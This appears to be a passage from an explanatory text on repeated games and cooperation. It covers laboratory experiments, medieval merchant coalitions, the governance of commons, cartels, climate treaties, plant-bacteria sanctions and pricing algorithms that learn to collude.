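In the first match, cooperation was only weakly related to the required share, but the treatments diverged as players gained experience. In treatments where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, it fell from 31% early in the session to 22% after more than 110 rounds, while it rose from 47% to 71% where it was risk dominant.

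The pooled data in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey have the same pattern. By the fifteenth match, 63% of people cooperated in the first round when cooperation was risk dominant, compared with 20% when it was not. Risk dominance does not guarantee cooperation either. In another treatment by Blonski and colleagues, with a δ of 7/8, cooperation was risk dominant but only about a third of participants attempted it. Cooperation rates are reliably high only when the required share is small.

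People seem to learn how cooperative their group is. In the pooled data, someone whose last partner began by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with the next one. If the previous match had lasted 15 rounds rather than five, that likelihood rose by another 6 points, even though match length was random. A few early encounters can therefore lead two groups with the same payoffs to different levels of cooperation. This matters most when the proportion of cooperative partners is close to the required share.

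The measure is based on only two strategies. One similar measure is the gap between the actual δ and the lowest δ at which cooperation is risk dominant. In the existing experiments, this gap is so closely correlated with the required share that Dal Bó and Fréchette could not tell which predicts better. The economist Andres derives another critical δ and reports that cooperation matched its predictions where the usual thresholds made different ones.

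### What strategies people use

When two people cooperate in every round, their choices don't show how they would have responded to cheating. Researchers therefore either ask participants to write down a complete plan for playing the game or estimate which mix of strategies best fits everyone's choices, allowing for mistakes. The two methods give broadly similar results. Always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat account for a majority of play in 15 of the 17 treatments that the survey examines, and for at least 70% in 11 of them.

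People therefore do punish defection, as the theory requires, but many use tit for tat, which is not a credible punishment. They rarely use win-stay, lose-shift, a subgame perfect alternative that cooperates after both players made the same choice and defects otherwise. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber suspect that people find it counterintuitive to cooperate right after mutual defection, as this strategy requires.

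Self-interest explains most cooperation in these games. Where cooperation is an equilibrium, people who give more money to strangers in a separate task are no more likely to cooperate. In one survey, most participants said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run. Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens let players choose one action in case the round was the last and another in case it was not. Players cooperated less in the last round, and few cooperated in it even when they knew their partner was cooperating. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust effect of gender, risk aversion or economics training. In one experiment, groups with high scores on an intelligence test learned to cooperate at a high δ while groups with lower scores did not, but nobody had yet confirmed that result.

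### Mistakes make people more lenient

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012) added random errors to the repeated game. The 384 participants, at Harvard, chose whether to pay 2 points to give a partner a larger amount, with a δ of 7/8. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each choice with probability 1/8. Players saw the move that resulted but not the one their partner had intended.

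When the gift was worth 3 points to the partner, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and people cooperated 32% of the time. When it was worth 4, 5 or 8 points, cooperative equilibria existed, and people cooperated 49% to 61% of the time. The next table covers games in which the gift was worth 8 points and the chance of an accident varied. It shows how often players cooperated overall, how often they kept cooperating right after a partner's first defection, and how often they offered cooperation again after punishing.

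| Chance of an accident | Cooperated overall | Let the first defection pass | Offered cooperation again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Many participants explained that they gave their partner the benefit of the doubt. Instead of playing tit for tat, they often waited for two or three defections in a row before punishing. This is sensible when a false alarm can end a profitable relationship, as in the example of the shopkeeper and the rats, but it can be exploited. A player who defects every other round is never punished by someone who punishes only after two defections in a row. No significant share of participants did this, so lenient players were rarely exploited in this way, even though their strategy is not an equilibrium.

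Nearly a quarter of participants still always defected when the gift was 8 points and accidents were frequent, although cooperative strategies earned more. Fudenberg and colleagues think these participants had not learned what others were doing, which is harder when accidents obscure it. FORRT's replication database entry, *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, records one successful replication of the experiment.

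People also cooperate when each player gets a separate noisy signal. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* compares perfect, public and private monitoring in the same underlying game and finds cooperation under all three. *Private Monitoring Revisited* finds that public signals produce more cooperation than private ones only when cooperation is costly and brings small benefits. Unlike Ben in the belief-free example, real players apparently do not need to be exactly indifferent between their actions to overlook some bad signals and punish others.

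### What talking adds

If doubt about a partner prevents cooperation, conversation might remove that doubt, even though promises are not binding. Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, tested this under three kinds of monitoring. Players could chat before every round, only before the first, or not at all. According to their 2018 working paper, 458 participants at the University of Konstanz each played seven matches with a δ of 0.8, and signals were wrong one time in ten.

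The payoffs made cooperation risky. Grim trigger was worth trying only if at least 40% of partners also played it under perfect monitoring, or about 76% with noisy signals. A two-minute chat before the match produced high cooperation at the start under all three kinds of monitoring. Cooperation lasted without further talk when players could see each other's actions, but when they saw only noisy signals, it declined unless they could keep talking.

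The conversations help to explain the difference. At first people used them to agree on what to do. Later they also used them to report what they had seen, and many players with private signals did so truthfully. Communication has this role in the theory of private monitoring. Talking also made people more lenient and forgiving.

Cooperation stayed high when people could talk before every round, although talking could in principle have undermined it by letting them renegotiate punishments. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Ennio Stacchetti tested the theory of renegotiation more directly by letting partners propose plans to each other. They added a medium level of effort to a game that had only high and low effort. Under their version of renegotiation-proofness, this lowered the best sustainable effort from high to medium, but participants rarely chose medium. Participants did punish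 more briefly when the theory predicted shorter punishments. The theory seems to describe people's punishments better than the effort they can sustain.

Communication does not always increase cooperation. Arechar, Dreber and Fudenberg (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, let players of a noisy game send messages about the action they intended. Messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high and reduced it when the returns were low. A promise can reassure players who would both gain by keeping it, but a player who would gain by cheating can also use one to mislead.

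### Paying to punish

Economists use public goods games to study punishment that costs the punisher money, unlike punishment in the forest trade. In a common design, each of four people gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a joint project. Each token put in pays 0.4 to every member, including the giver, for a total of 1.6. If everyone gives everything, each earns 32 tokens, but each does best by giving nothing. After seeing what the others gave, members can pay 1 token to reduce another member's earnings by 3.

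If group members will never meet again, self-interest gives them no reason to pay to punish each other and, without the threat of punishment, no reason to contribute. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested this prediction in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002) with 240 students, who joined a new group every round and never met the same person twice. About 84% of them paid to punish at least once. In roughly three quarters of punishments, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less. Nearly 40% of participants contributed all their tokens in the last round with punishment, while nearly 60% contributed none in the last round without it.

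The punishers could not benefit, because only the offender's later groups would gain from the higher contributions. Many people therefore punish even when they could safely leave it to others. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger at free riders. This willingness to punish makes some threats credible that standard theory rules out, because the theory assumes that players care only about their own earnings.

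But each token spent on punishment destroys 4 tokens in total, while each extra token contributed to the project creates a net gain of only 0.6. A punishment must raise later contributions by about seven tokens for the group to break even, and a short game may not leave enough time for that. In *The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment* (2008), Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton kept 207 participants in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. Punishment raised contributions in both cases, but over 10 rounds its costs outweighed the gains. Over 50 rounds, groups with punishment earned more than groups without it, because members contributed nearly everything and seldom had to punish anyone.

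This result depends on members seeing who gave what. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (2012) reports a similar experiment with long games of known length. With accurate information, harsher punishments raised net earnings. With noisy information, an ordinary punishment option lowered net earnings even in the long run, and a severe one left them about the same as with no punishment. *Self-governance in noisy social dilemmas* (Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni, 2017) describes earlier experiments in which poor monitoring led to far more misdirected punishment and less cooperation.

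Some people punish cooperators on purpose. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the four-person game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 of the 20 tokens in Boston to fewer than 6 in Athens. In some cities, participants punished high contributors as much as low contributors, which could cancel the benefit of allowing punishment. This antisocial punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Part of it is probably revenge, since people who give little can expect generous members to have punished them. The comparison cannot establish whether weak institutions cause antisocial punishment or the reverse, but it does show that results from students in Zurich or Boston cannot safely be generalised.

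Even well-aimed punishment may not benefit the punisher. In *Winners Don't Punish* (2008), Anna Dreber, David Rand, Drew Fudenberg and Martin Nowak gave players of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a δ of 3/4 the extra option of paying 1 to make the partner lose 4. This option resembles the harmful action H in the forest trade, which in theory can sustain cooperation at a lower δ. It raised cooperation from about 21% to 52% with one set of payoffs and from 43% to 60% with another, but average earnings did not rise. The people who earned most rarely used it and answered defection with defection, while low earners more often paid to punish. When two people can stop cooperating with each other, that seems to be a better response than paying to punish. In a larger group, withholding contributions also hurts the members who contributed, so a punishment aimed at one person is more useful.

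In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to join a group that could punish them. In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could pay to punish or reward each other. About a third chose the group with sanctions at first, but by the end more than 90% were in it and contributing almost everything, while contributions in the other group had collapsed.

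Enough of the early arrivals in the group with sanctions were willing to punish at their own expense to make free riding unprofitable. As others saw the higher earnings and joined, there was less free riding to punish, so enforcing the rule cost little. The move took time because the group with sanctions earned less at first, and a single vote at the outset would probably have rejected sanctions. Participants could also see every contribution exactly. Judging by the 2012 experiment, they might have had good reason to stay in the group without sanctions if that information had been noisy.

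## Evidence from history, markets, treaties and nature

Participants in an experiment risk a few dollars over an hour or two. A merchant who trusted the wrong agent could lose a year's profit, and a village that overgrazed its pasture could lose its living. Some agreements lasted for generations under such stakes, so cooperation without an outside enforcer is clearly possible outside the laboratory. Records of disputes sometimes show how it worked, but not what would have happened without the punishments. Agreements that failed early also left fewer records than those that lasted, and nobody knows the payoffs or δ precisely enough to test a threshold. Researchers can often establish what a cheat stood to gain, how others found out, what they did about it, and why they were willing to act.

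### Merchants and their distant agents

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants from North Africa who did business across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Their letters survive because a synagogue in Old Cairo had a storeroom, the Geniza, for discarded writings that might contain the name of God. A merchant in Cairo who sent goods to Palermo usually relied on an agent there to sell them. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

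Greif (1993) argued in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* that a coalition of traders solved this problem. Members hired only other members and never hired an agent who had cheated a member. If a known cheat did business as a merchant, agents could cheat him without damaging their own standing, much as traders in good standing can punish a cheat in Kandori's model.

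In Greif's model, a merchant in Tunis refuses to hire someone who cheated a stranger in Cairo because someone with a clean record costs less to employ. The cheat is no more dishonest by nature than anyone else, but other merchants won't hire him in future, so he has less to lose by cheating again and needs higher pay to stay honest.

Suppose an agent can steal 5, outside work pays nothing and δ is 0.9. Each round, an honest agent has a 20% chance of losing his post for unrelated reasons, and an agent with a clean record but no post has a 50% chance of finding one. The table shows the lowest pay per round that keeps an agent honest.

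| Merchants who hear of a breach and refuse to hire the cheat | Pay for an agent with a clean record | Pay for a known cheat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.58 | 1.40 |
| Half | 1.89 | 2.30 |
| None | 3.20 | 3.20 |

In the first row, the boycott holds without anyone having to punish merchants who break it. In the last row, merchants expect each other to ignore the cheat's past, so they have no reason to care about it themselves. In both cases, merchants act on their expectations and so make them come true. The middle row shows that a boycott can work even if news reaches only half of the merchants, which is relevant to the historical dispute.

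In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) reread the letters and concluded that no such coalition had existed. They pointed out that the traders registered partnerships in court, sued each other over debts and sometimes had Muslim authorities send soldiers to collect. The traders also formed partnerships with Muslims. News travelled so slowly that two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Gossip was also unreliable, and traders did not always act on it. One told his partner that he would never have gone into business with him if he had believed the gossip.

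Edwards and Ogilvie found only five cases in Greif's work that might be direct evidence of collective punishment. The best known concerns Abun ben Zedaka of Jerusalem, who complained in a letter in 1055 that everyone was accusing him of taking a Maghribi's money. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily cut their ties with him. Edwards and Ogilvie replied that the letter names only one man who had stopped writing to him and mentions no merchant in Sicily, and that Abun's accusers had gone to court.

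In his reply, *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) says that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which could mean any place where people gathered. He also cites another letter, in which Abun wrote that nobody "in these lands" would go into business with him. This makes a wider loss of business quite likely. The claim about Sicily is weaker because it depends partly on the assumption that a correspondent in Alexandria would have told his relatives there.

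In another case, from about 1040, a trader in Cairo accused Yahya ben Musa of Tunisia of withholding his money. After a power of attorney against Yahya arrived in Tunisia and became widely known, people who owed money to his late father's estate refused to pay. Edwards and Ogilvie attribute this to the legal system. Greif replies that the accuser had already appealed to the court several times without getting his money, and was now threatening to publicise the affair as far as Jerusalem. The two accounts are more compatible than either side allows, because the court made the accusation public and other traders punished him.

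Greif also compares the Maghribis with the merchants of Genoa, who he thinks relied more on courts and on each merchant's own dealings with his agents. He rechecked his critics' references and found between six and ten Muslims among at least 550 agents and partners, or less than 2%. In Genoa, by contrast, people from outside the city sent or carried at least 18% of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. Among the Maghribis, 71% of regular traders acted as both merchants and agents, compared with 21% in Genoa. Greif's model predicts this, because a trader with his own goods abroad has more to lose when others withhold payment.

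These figures measure slightly different things, and a shared language or religion could also explain why the Maghribis hired each other. Greif answers that Jews and Muslims often went into business together in other ways. In one collection of 105 legal documents about partnerships, three industrial partnerships had a Muslim partner, but none of the documents concerned an agent in long-distance trade.

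Edwards and Ogilvie later moderated their position. In the published version of *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, they accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped enforce contracts. Greif says he never denied that the traders used courts. The two sides still disagree about how much each mechanism mattered, and the surviving letters may not settle the question.

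Two other studies support a middle position. *Making Reputation Work* (Goldberg, 2011) finds that the business community did use reputation to enforce agreements, though not in the way Greif proposed. *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein, 2019) draws on more than 200 letters and describes clusters of traders in each port, with a few strong ties between ports. News could collect in a cluster and travel along those ties. A merchant only needed to learn about an agent before hiring him, which is much less demanding than making every breach known from Spain to Constantinople.

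### Institutions that wear themselves out

In *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, Greif and Laitin (2004) argue that an institution can change without an outside shock, even if nobody gains by departing from it today, because it slowly alters the conditions it depends on. They call these conditions quasi-parameters. Wealth, military strength and loyalty can be treated as fixed when we ask whether an institution is an equilibrium today, but the institution itself may change them over decades. It is self-reinforcing if those changes allow it to survive in more situations, and self-undermining if they allow it to survive in fewer.

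In medieval Genoa, rival clans founded a self-governing commune around 1096. Each clan expected the other to seize the city if it got the chance, and each was strong enough to deter the other. Peace made the city rich, which gave each clan more reason to seize it.

Suppose each of two clans receives half of the city's wealth in peacetime. A clan with a temporary advantage would win a war with probability 0.6 and take everything, but fighting would cost it 10. Attacking is worthwhile once the city's wealth exceeds 100. Now suppose a hostile emperor nearby makes fighting at home more dangerous, raising its cost to 30. The clans then keep the peace until wealth reaches 300. A city with wealth of 80 is peaceful without any threat. If its wealth grows to 200 while the emperor is nearby, it stays peaceful, but the clans go to war as soon as he turns away.

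Greif and Laitin think this is roughly what happened. While Emperor Frederick Barbarossa threatened northern Italy from 1154, Genoa's clans cooperated and expanded their trade. In 1164 civil wars in Germany drew him away, and Genoa fell into a long civil war of its own.

In 1194 the clans agreed to hire an outsider, the *podestà*, to govern for a year with his own soldiers. If one clan attacked the other, he would fight for the defender. This threat was credible because he received his pay at the end of his term, and a clan that conquered the city would have no reason to pay him. The arrangement restored peace for a time, but the clans still had reason to prepare for war. They fortified their districts, recruited followers and taught their members to avenge insults, until no *podestà* could keep the clans' power balanced.

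Venice's clans expected everyone to unite against any clan that tried to seize power, and the city's rules gave every clan a share of its offices. Venetians chose their head of state by picking a committee of thirty by lot, then going through nine more rounds of drawing lots and delegating. Under this system, no clan could gain much from having soldiers or followers, so clans gradually mattered less and the agreement became easier to keep.

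Two cities provide only a weak test, especially when the theory comes after the events. Greif and Laitin also suggest that Venice may have started with more evenly matched clans and had a series of able leaders, either of which could have helped its institutions last. Still, they point out that an agreement can work well for decades while increasing the temptation to break it, a danger that an ordinary equilibrium analysis would miss.

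### Shared pastures and canals

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. One of her cases in *Governing the Commons* (1990) is Törbel, a Swiss village whose residents have regulated their high pasture since the fifteenth century. A family that sent an extra cow up the mountain would get all of that cow's milk, while every family shared the damage to the grass. A rule of 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows than they could feed through the winter. Winter hay came from a family's own land, so the rule tied each family's use of the pasture to something its neighbours could easily see.

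The villagers counted the cows as soon as the herd reached the pasture, and later used the count to divide the summer's cheese. A local official fined families that exceeded their limit and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to punish his neighbours.

The weakness of paying an official out of fines is that he earns nothing when everyone obeys. Suppose it costs him 1 to inspect a family, the fine is 10, his share is 5, and a family gains 2 by cheating, before any fine. He stops inspecting if fewer than one family in five cheats, and families start cheating if he inspects fewer than one in five. Some cheating and some inspection therefore persist. Törbel largely avoided this problem because the villagers had to count the cows anyway to divide the cheese.

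Irrigation can make monitoring just as easy, because farmers who take water in turn can watch each other without making a special trip. The next farmer is already waiting by the canal, so he notices if the one before him takes too long, and the farmer taking water can see whether the next one opens his gate too early.

Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting systems tended to share, which she called design principles:

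1. Clear boundaries around the resource and the group entitled to use it.
2. Rules that suit local conditions and match what people take to what they contribute.
3. A say in changing the rules for most of the people they affect.
4. Monitoring by the users themselves or by people answerable to them.
5. Graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with the seriousness and number of offences.
6. Cheap, local ways to settle disputes.
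7. Freedom to organise without interference from the government.
8. For larger systems, several layers of organisation.

Abreu's result that the harshest credible punishment deters best assumes that nobody makes mistakes. In a village, a family may miscount its cows or take water in desperation during a drought, and a ruinous first penalty could drive away a useful member. A small first fine is less risky and still shows everyone else that cheats get caught, which makes them more willing to obey. Ostrom estimated that fifteenth-century farmers in the Spanish irrigation system of Castellón had about 25,000 opportunities to steal water for every 200 recorded thefts, a recorded rate of less than 1%. Undetected thefts would make the true rate higher.

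These sanctions also differ from the group version of tit for tat in FAO's *The role of decentralized punishment*, in which everyone defects after a single defection. That strategy is an equilibrium, but in Törbel it would mean every family overgrazing the pasture because one had sent an extra cow. A fine affects only the offender, so the others can keep cooperating while they punish.

Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies of the eight principles in 2010 and found good support for them, although they split three of the principles into two parts each. In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. They found that monitoring mattered more for resources that stay in place, such as forests, while clear rules about membership mattered more for mobile ones, such as fish. Rules that suited local conditions mattered for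 both.

A successful community may find it easier to organise monitoring, so these comparisons cannot show that monitoring caused the success. In 2021, Tara Slough and colleagues addressed this problem with randomised trials in six countries, comparing 400 communities where they introduced community monitoring with 347 others. Use of the shared resource fell and users were more satisfied, but both effects were modest. Outsiders can apparently help a community start monitoring, though a year of it does not reproduce the system Törbel built over centuries.

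### Railways and price wars

Members of a cartel also share a resource, the high price. The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried grain and other freight from Chicago to the east coast. When it began in 1879, federal law did not yet ban such agreements, but the courts would not enforce them. Each railway had an agreed share of the traffic and could win more by secretly offering shippers a discount. The committee published weekly traffic figures for each railway, so a railway could see when it was losing traffic but could not tell whether a rival had cheated or just had a good week.

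This is close to the situation that Green and Porter modelled. Robert Porter (1983) tested their theory on 328 weeks of data from 1880 to 1886, using a statistical method that sorted weeks into cooperation and price war. He estimated that prices were about 66% higher in cooperative weeks and freight volume about a third lower. As the theory predicts, the market switched between two kinds of behaviour rather than drifting with demand. The punishment was credible because a railway could not profit by keeping its price high once its rivals had cut theirs.

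Glenn Ellison (1994) found that the price wars were more likely after one railway had carried a suspiciously large share of the traffic, which suggests that cartel members were responding to possible evidence of cheating. He found little support for a rival theory in which cartels break down during booms. He also suggested that some railways may really have cut prices in secret. Nobody cheats in Green and Porter's equilibrium, but it is hard to tell from the data whether a railway gained traffic through a secret discount or good luck.

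Price wars like these do not seem to end most cartels. Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow (2006) reviewed many studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, with wide variation. Cheating destroyed some, but new competitors and disagreements over how to adapt to changing conditions were bigger problems. In a later study of prosecuted international cartels, they found that those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse. Cartels with a plan for compensating members when sales shifted tended to last longer.

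Retaliation may be a symptom of a cartel in trouble, and researchers know little about undetected cartels. The finding still agrees with the theory of noisy signals, in which payments between members waste less than joint punishment. In the 1990s, for example, the makers of citric acid compared their sales, and a firm that had sold more than its quota bought from firms that had sold less. Joseph Harrington and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2011) showed that such a scheme can be an equilibrium even though each firm must report its own sales, because the payments can make lying unprofitable. Pricing algorithms, which can track rivals' posted prices continuously, may make some of this reporting unnecessary.

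### Treaties that countries want to keep

A country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country, and no court can force it to join a treaty or stay in one. Scott Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how many countries would sign a treaty if each could leave freely and the remaining members then did what was best for them as a group.

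Suppose there are 100 identical countries. A country that cuts its emissions pays 5, and every country, including itself, gains 2. No country would cut its emissions alone, but if all 100 did, each would pay 5 and gain 200.

A treaty with three members is stable. Each member gets 6 − 5 = 1. If one leaves, the other two stop cutting, because each would gain only 4 at a cost of 5, and the country that left gets 0. With four members, each gets 3, but a country that left would get 6 because the other three would still find it worthwhile to cut, so the treaty does not grow beyond three members. The next table gives results for different costs.

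| Cost of cutting emissions | Countries that sign | World's gain under the treaty | World's gain if all 100 cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 585 | 19,500 |
| 51 | 26 | 3,874 | 14,900 |
| 195 | 98 | 490 | 500 |

Treaties attract many members only when cooperation achieves little. When cutting emissions is cheap and valuable, a few countries will do it whatever the others decide, so the others can safely stay out.

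Under the folk theorem, all 100 countries can cooperate if the game is repeated. But Barrett (1999) also required that countries not prefer to cancel the punishment. Suppose a country that cheats must do penance by cutting its emissions for a round while the other 99 stop cutting theirs. Each of the 99 then gets 2 instead of 195, so they would all rather forgive the cheater. Under this kind of punishment, the treaty again works for only three countries.

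Camilla Froyn and Jon Hovi (2008) avoided this result by letting only a few countries punish. If two countries stop cutting for a round and everyone else continues, those two get 196 instead of 195, so they gain by punishing. The offender gains 3 by cheating and loses 4 in the next round, so all 100 countries can cooperate if δ is at least 3/4. The other 97 also lose 4 and would like to cancel the punishment, but the two punishers would refuse. Barrett's pessimism therefore depends partly on which punishments are allowed. Even so, it is hard to imagine governments accepting a treaty that rewards two countries by letting them pollute while bystanders lose.

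Actual climate treaties have had much weaker punishments. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin and announced in 2011 that it would withdraw, so it never faced this penalty.

A penalty works better if a country cannot escape it by leaving the treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that did not join. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The trade restrictions were probably only part of the reason, because substitutes were fairly cheap and poor countries received help with the cost.

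William Nordhaus (2015) proposed a similar approach to climate change in *Climate Clubs*. Members would agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In the 100-country example, a country that stays out saves 3, so any trade penalty above 3 makes joining worthwhile. If each member's tariff costs an outsider 0.1, the club grows on its own once it has more than 30 members, but a smaller club may never reach that size.

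Members have a reason to punish outsiders with the tariff because a small one can improve the members' terms of trade. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions and found that low tariffs could support broad participation at a carbon price of $25 a tonne, but at $100 even a 10% tariff left many regions outside. His main results assume that outsiders do not retaliate with their own tariffs, which is a large assumption for a country with a powerful trading partner outside the club.

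No such club exists in 2026. The Climate Club that the G7 countries started has no tariff on outsiders, and the Paris Agreement has no penalty for missing a target or leaving, as the United States did for the second time in January 2026. The closest thing is the European Union's carbon border charge, which applies to imports from 2026 onwards. It covers a few products, including steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser, and charges importers for the emissions from making them, minus any carbon price already paid abroad. A foreign government can therefore keep the revenue at home by pricing carbon itself. But the charge affects only a small part of most countries' trade, so it gives them much less reason to act than Nordhaus's tariff on all goods would.

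### Soybeans and their bacteria

Sanctions can also work between partners that neither reason nor make agreements. Soybean roots house bacteria called rhizobia in small lumps called nodules. The bacteria fix nitrogen, which means they turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant supplies them with sugars. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to reproduce. Many strains may share one plant, so a strain that fixed no nitrogen could still get sugars while the others did the work.

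Toby Kiers and colleagues (2003) tested whether soybeans prevent this. They surrounded some nitrogen-fixing bacteria with a mixture of argon and oxygen, which left them almost no nitrogen to fix. This made the bacteria behave like cheats without changing their genes. The team did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's roots and to single nodules. In each case, the bacteria that fixed almost no nitrogen produced about half as many offspring as those that fixed it normally. The plants seemed to be reducing the oxygen supply to unproductive nodules.

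The experimenters could compare the same partners with and without cheating, which historians cannot do. Separate nodules let the plant respond to one group of bacteria at a time, much as a mark against a single trader's bag allows a response to that trader alone in the forest trade. Punishing also does the plant little harm, because it can send the sugars it saves to more productive nodules.

The bacteria do not foresee sanctions, and the threat of them does not change what an individual bacterium does. Strains that fix nitrogen leave more descendants, so cooperation spreads over generations. Sanctions can therefore work on partners without foresight if something else, such as natural selection, makes the better-rewarded behaviour more common. The outcome depends on how many offspring a cheating strain gains or loses, and the discount factor has no direct counterpart. This includes offspring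 in nodules that the cheating strain shares with a cooperative one, where it may be harder for the plant to punish one strain without the other.

Plants' ability to sanction poor bacteria can also weaken. Kiers and colleagues (2007) took soybean varieties from about six decades of breeding and grew them with mixtures of good and poor bacteria. Compared with older varieties, newer ones yielded a smaller share of what they could with good bacteria alone. One likely reason is that breeders selected plants in fertilised soil, where a plant gets nitrogen whether or not its bacteria provide any, so the breeders had no reason to notice this weakening.

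## Experiments with learning algorithms and language models

Like the soybean's bacteria, a pricing program that learns by trial and error needs no foresight. It tries prices, records the profits and gradually favours the prices that have earned the most. When competing sellers cooperate, they keep prices high at their customers' expense, so economists and competition authorities want to know whether such programs can learn to collude without being programmed to.

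### Pricing by trial and error

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let learning programs set prices for two simulated firms. They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation. After every round it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

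new estimate = (1−α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the program learns. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, and it makes these random choices less often over time.

Each program chose among 15 prices, remembered only the two firms' last prices and had a δ of 0.95. The programs had no instructions to collude and no way to communicate. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they typically settled on prices that gave the firms 70% to 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made. With four firms, the share was still more than half.

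High prices could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round after the learning had finished. The other program cut its own price in the next round, and both then raised their prices step by step to about the old level. In most cases the price cut reduced the firm's overall profit. This pattern resembles Abreu's stick and carrot, although the theory was not built into the programs. The programs also earned less from collusion when the experimenters lowered δ.

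Programs that cannot threaten each other sometimes cooperate too, which casts doubt on the role of threats. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) studies Q-learners that cannot retaliate because they have no memory of past play. In a family of prisoner's dilemmas, they still cooperated much of the time when the payoff from mutual cooperation was high enough.

The forest trade shows how this can happen. Suppose Ada's and Ben's programs consider only immediate earnings, and each starts by estimating that a full bag earns 2.5 and an empty one slightly more. Both leave empty bags and earn 1, so their estimates for an empty bag soon fall below 2.5. Both then switch to full bags and earn 3. If Ada's program later tries an empty bag, it earns 5 and leaves another. Ben's program now earns 0 from full bags, so it switches to empty ones too. Both earn 1 until their estimates for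 an empty bag fall far enough for them to switch back. Each program comes to associate empty bags with low earnings only because the two tend to switch together. A cleverer rival could exploit them, since no credible threat supports their cooperation.

Prices also depend on how the programs learn. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2022) found that prices were much closer to the competitive level when each program also updated its estimates for prices it had not charged, by working out what those prices would have earned.

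These doubts do not refute the 2020 result, because those programs had a memory and did retaliate. In 2025 Calvano, Quentin Bertrand, Juan Duque and Gauthier Gidel proved that a Q-learner training against itself can learn win-stay, lose-shift in the repeated prisoner's dilemma instead of permanent defection. That strategy punishes cheating for one round, so it deters a cheat only if T − R ≤ δ(R − P). With the forest payoffs, a cheat gains 2 now and loses 2 next month, so the punishment is too small to deter cheating at any δ below 1.

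Bernhard Kasberger, Simon Martin, Hans-Theo Normann and Tobias Werner compared learning programs with people in *Algorithmic Cooperation* (2023). Largely the same conditions raised cooperation in both, but the programs used different strategies from people and cooperated less when cooperation was very risky or was not an equilibrium. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) likewise suggests that simulated Q-learners can help explain when people cooperate. Some theory behind the similarity appears in Garrido-Merchán's *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which describes how noisy independent learners select the risk-dominant equilibrium even when another equilibrium gives everyone a higher payoff.

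### From simulated markets to real ones

German petrol stations provide the best-known field evidence. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu (2024) inferred adoption from sudden changes in a station's behaviour, such as how often it changed its prices. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with a local competitor. In markets with two stations, margins rose only if both adopted, and then by more than a quarter.

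This pattern fits collusion, since software that only predicted demand better should also have helped stations without competitors. But nobody could override a station's software to see whether its rival retaliated. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay (2023) showed that fast software can also raise prices above the usual competitive level without collusion or punishment, because a firm gains less from undercutting a rival whose software responds at once.

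Recent court cases and legislation mostly concern firms that share software or data. In August 2025 a United States appeals court ruled that hotels on the Las Vegas Strip had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. In November 2025 RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, agreed in a proposed settlement to stop basing its recommendations on competitors' current private data. Since January 2026 a California law has barred firms from using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. These developments don't settle what to do about separate programs that learn on their own to keep prices high. Competition law generally forbids agreements to keep prices high, and the programs in the 2020 experiment never made one in the ordinary sense.

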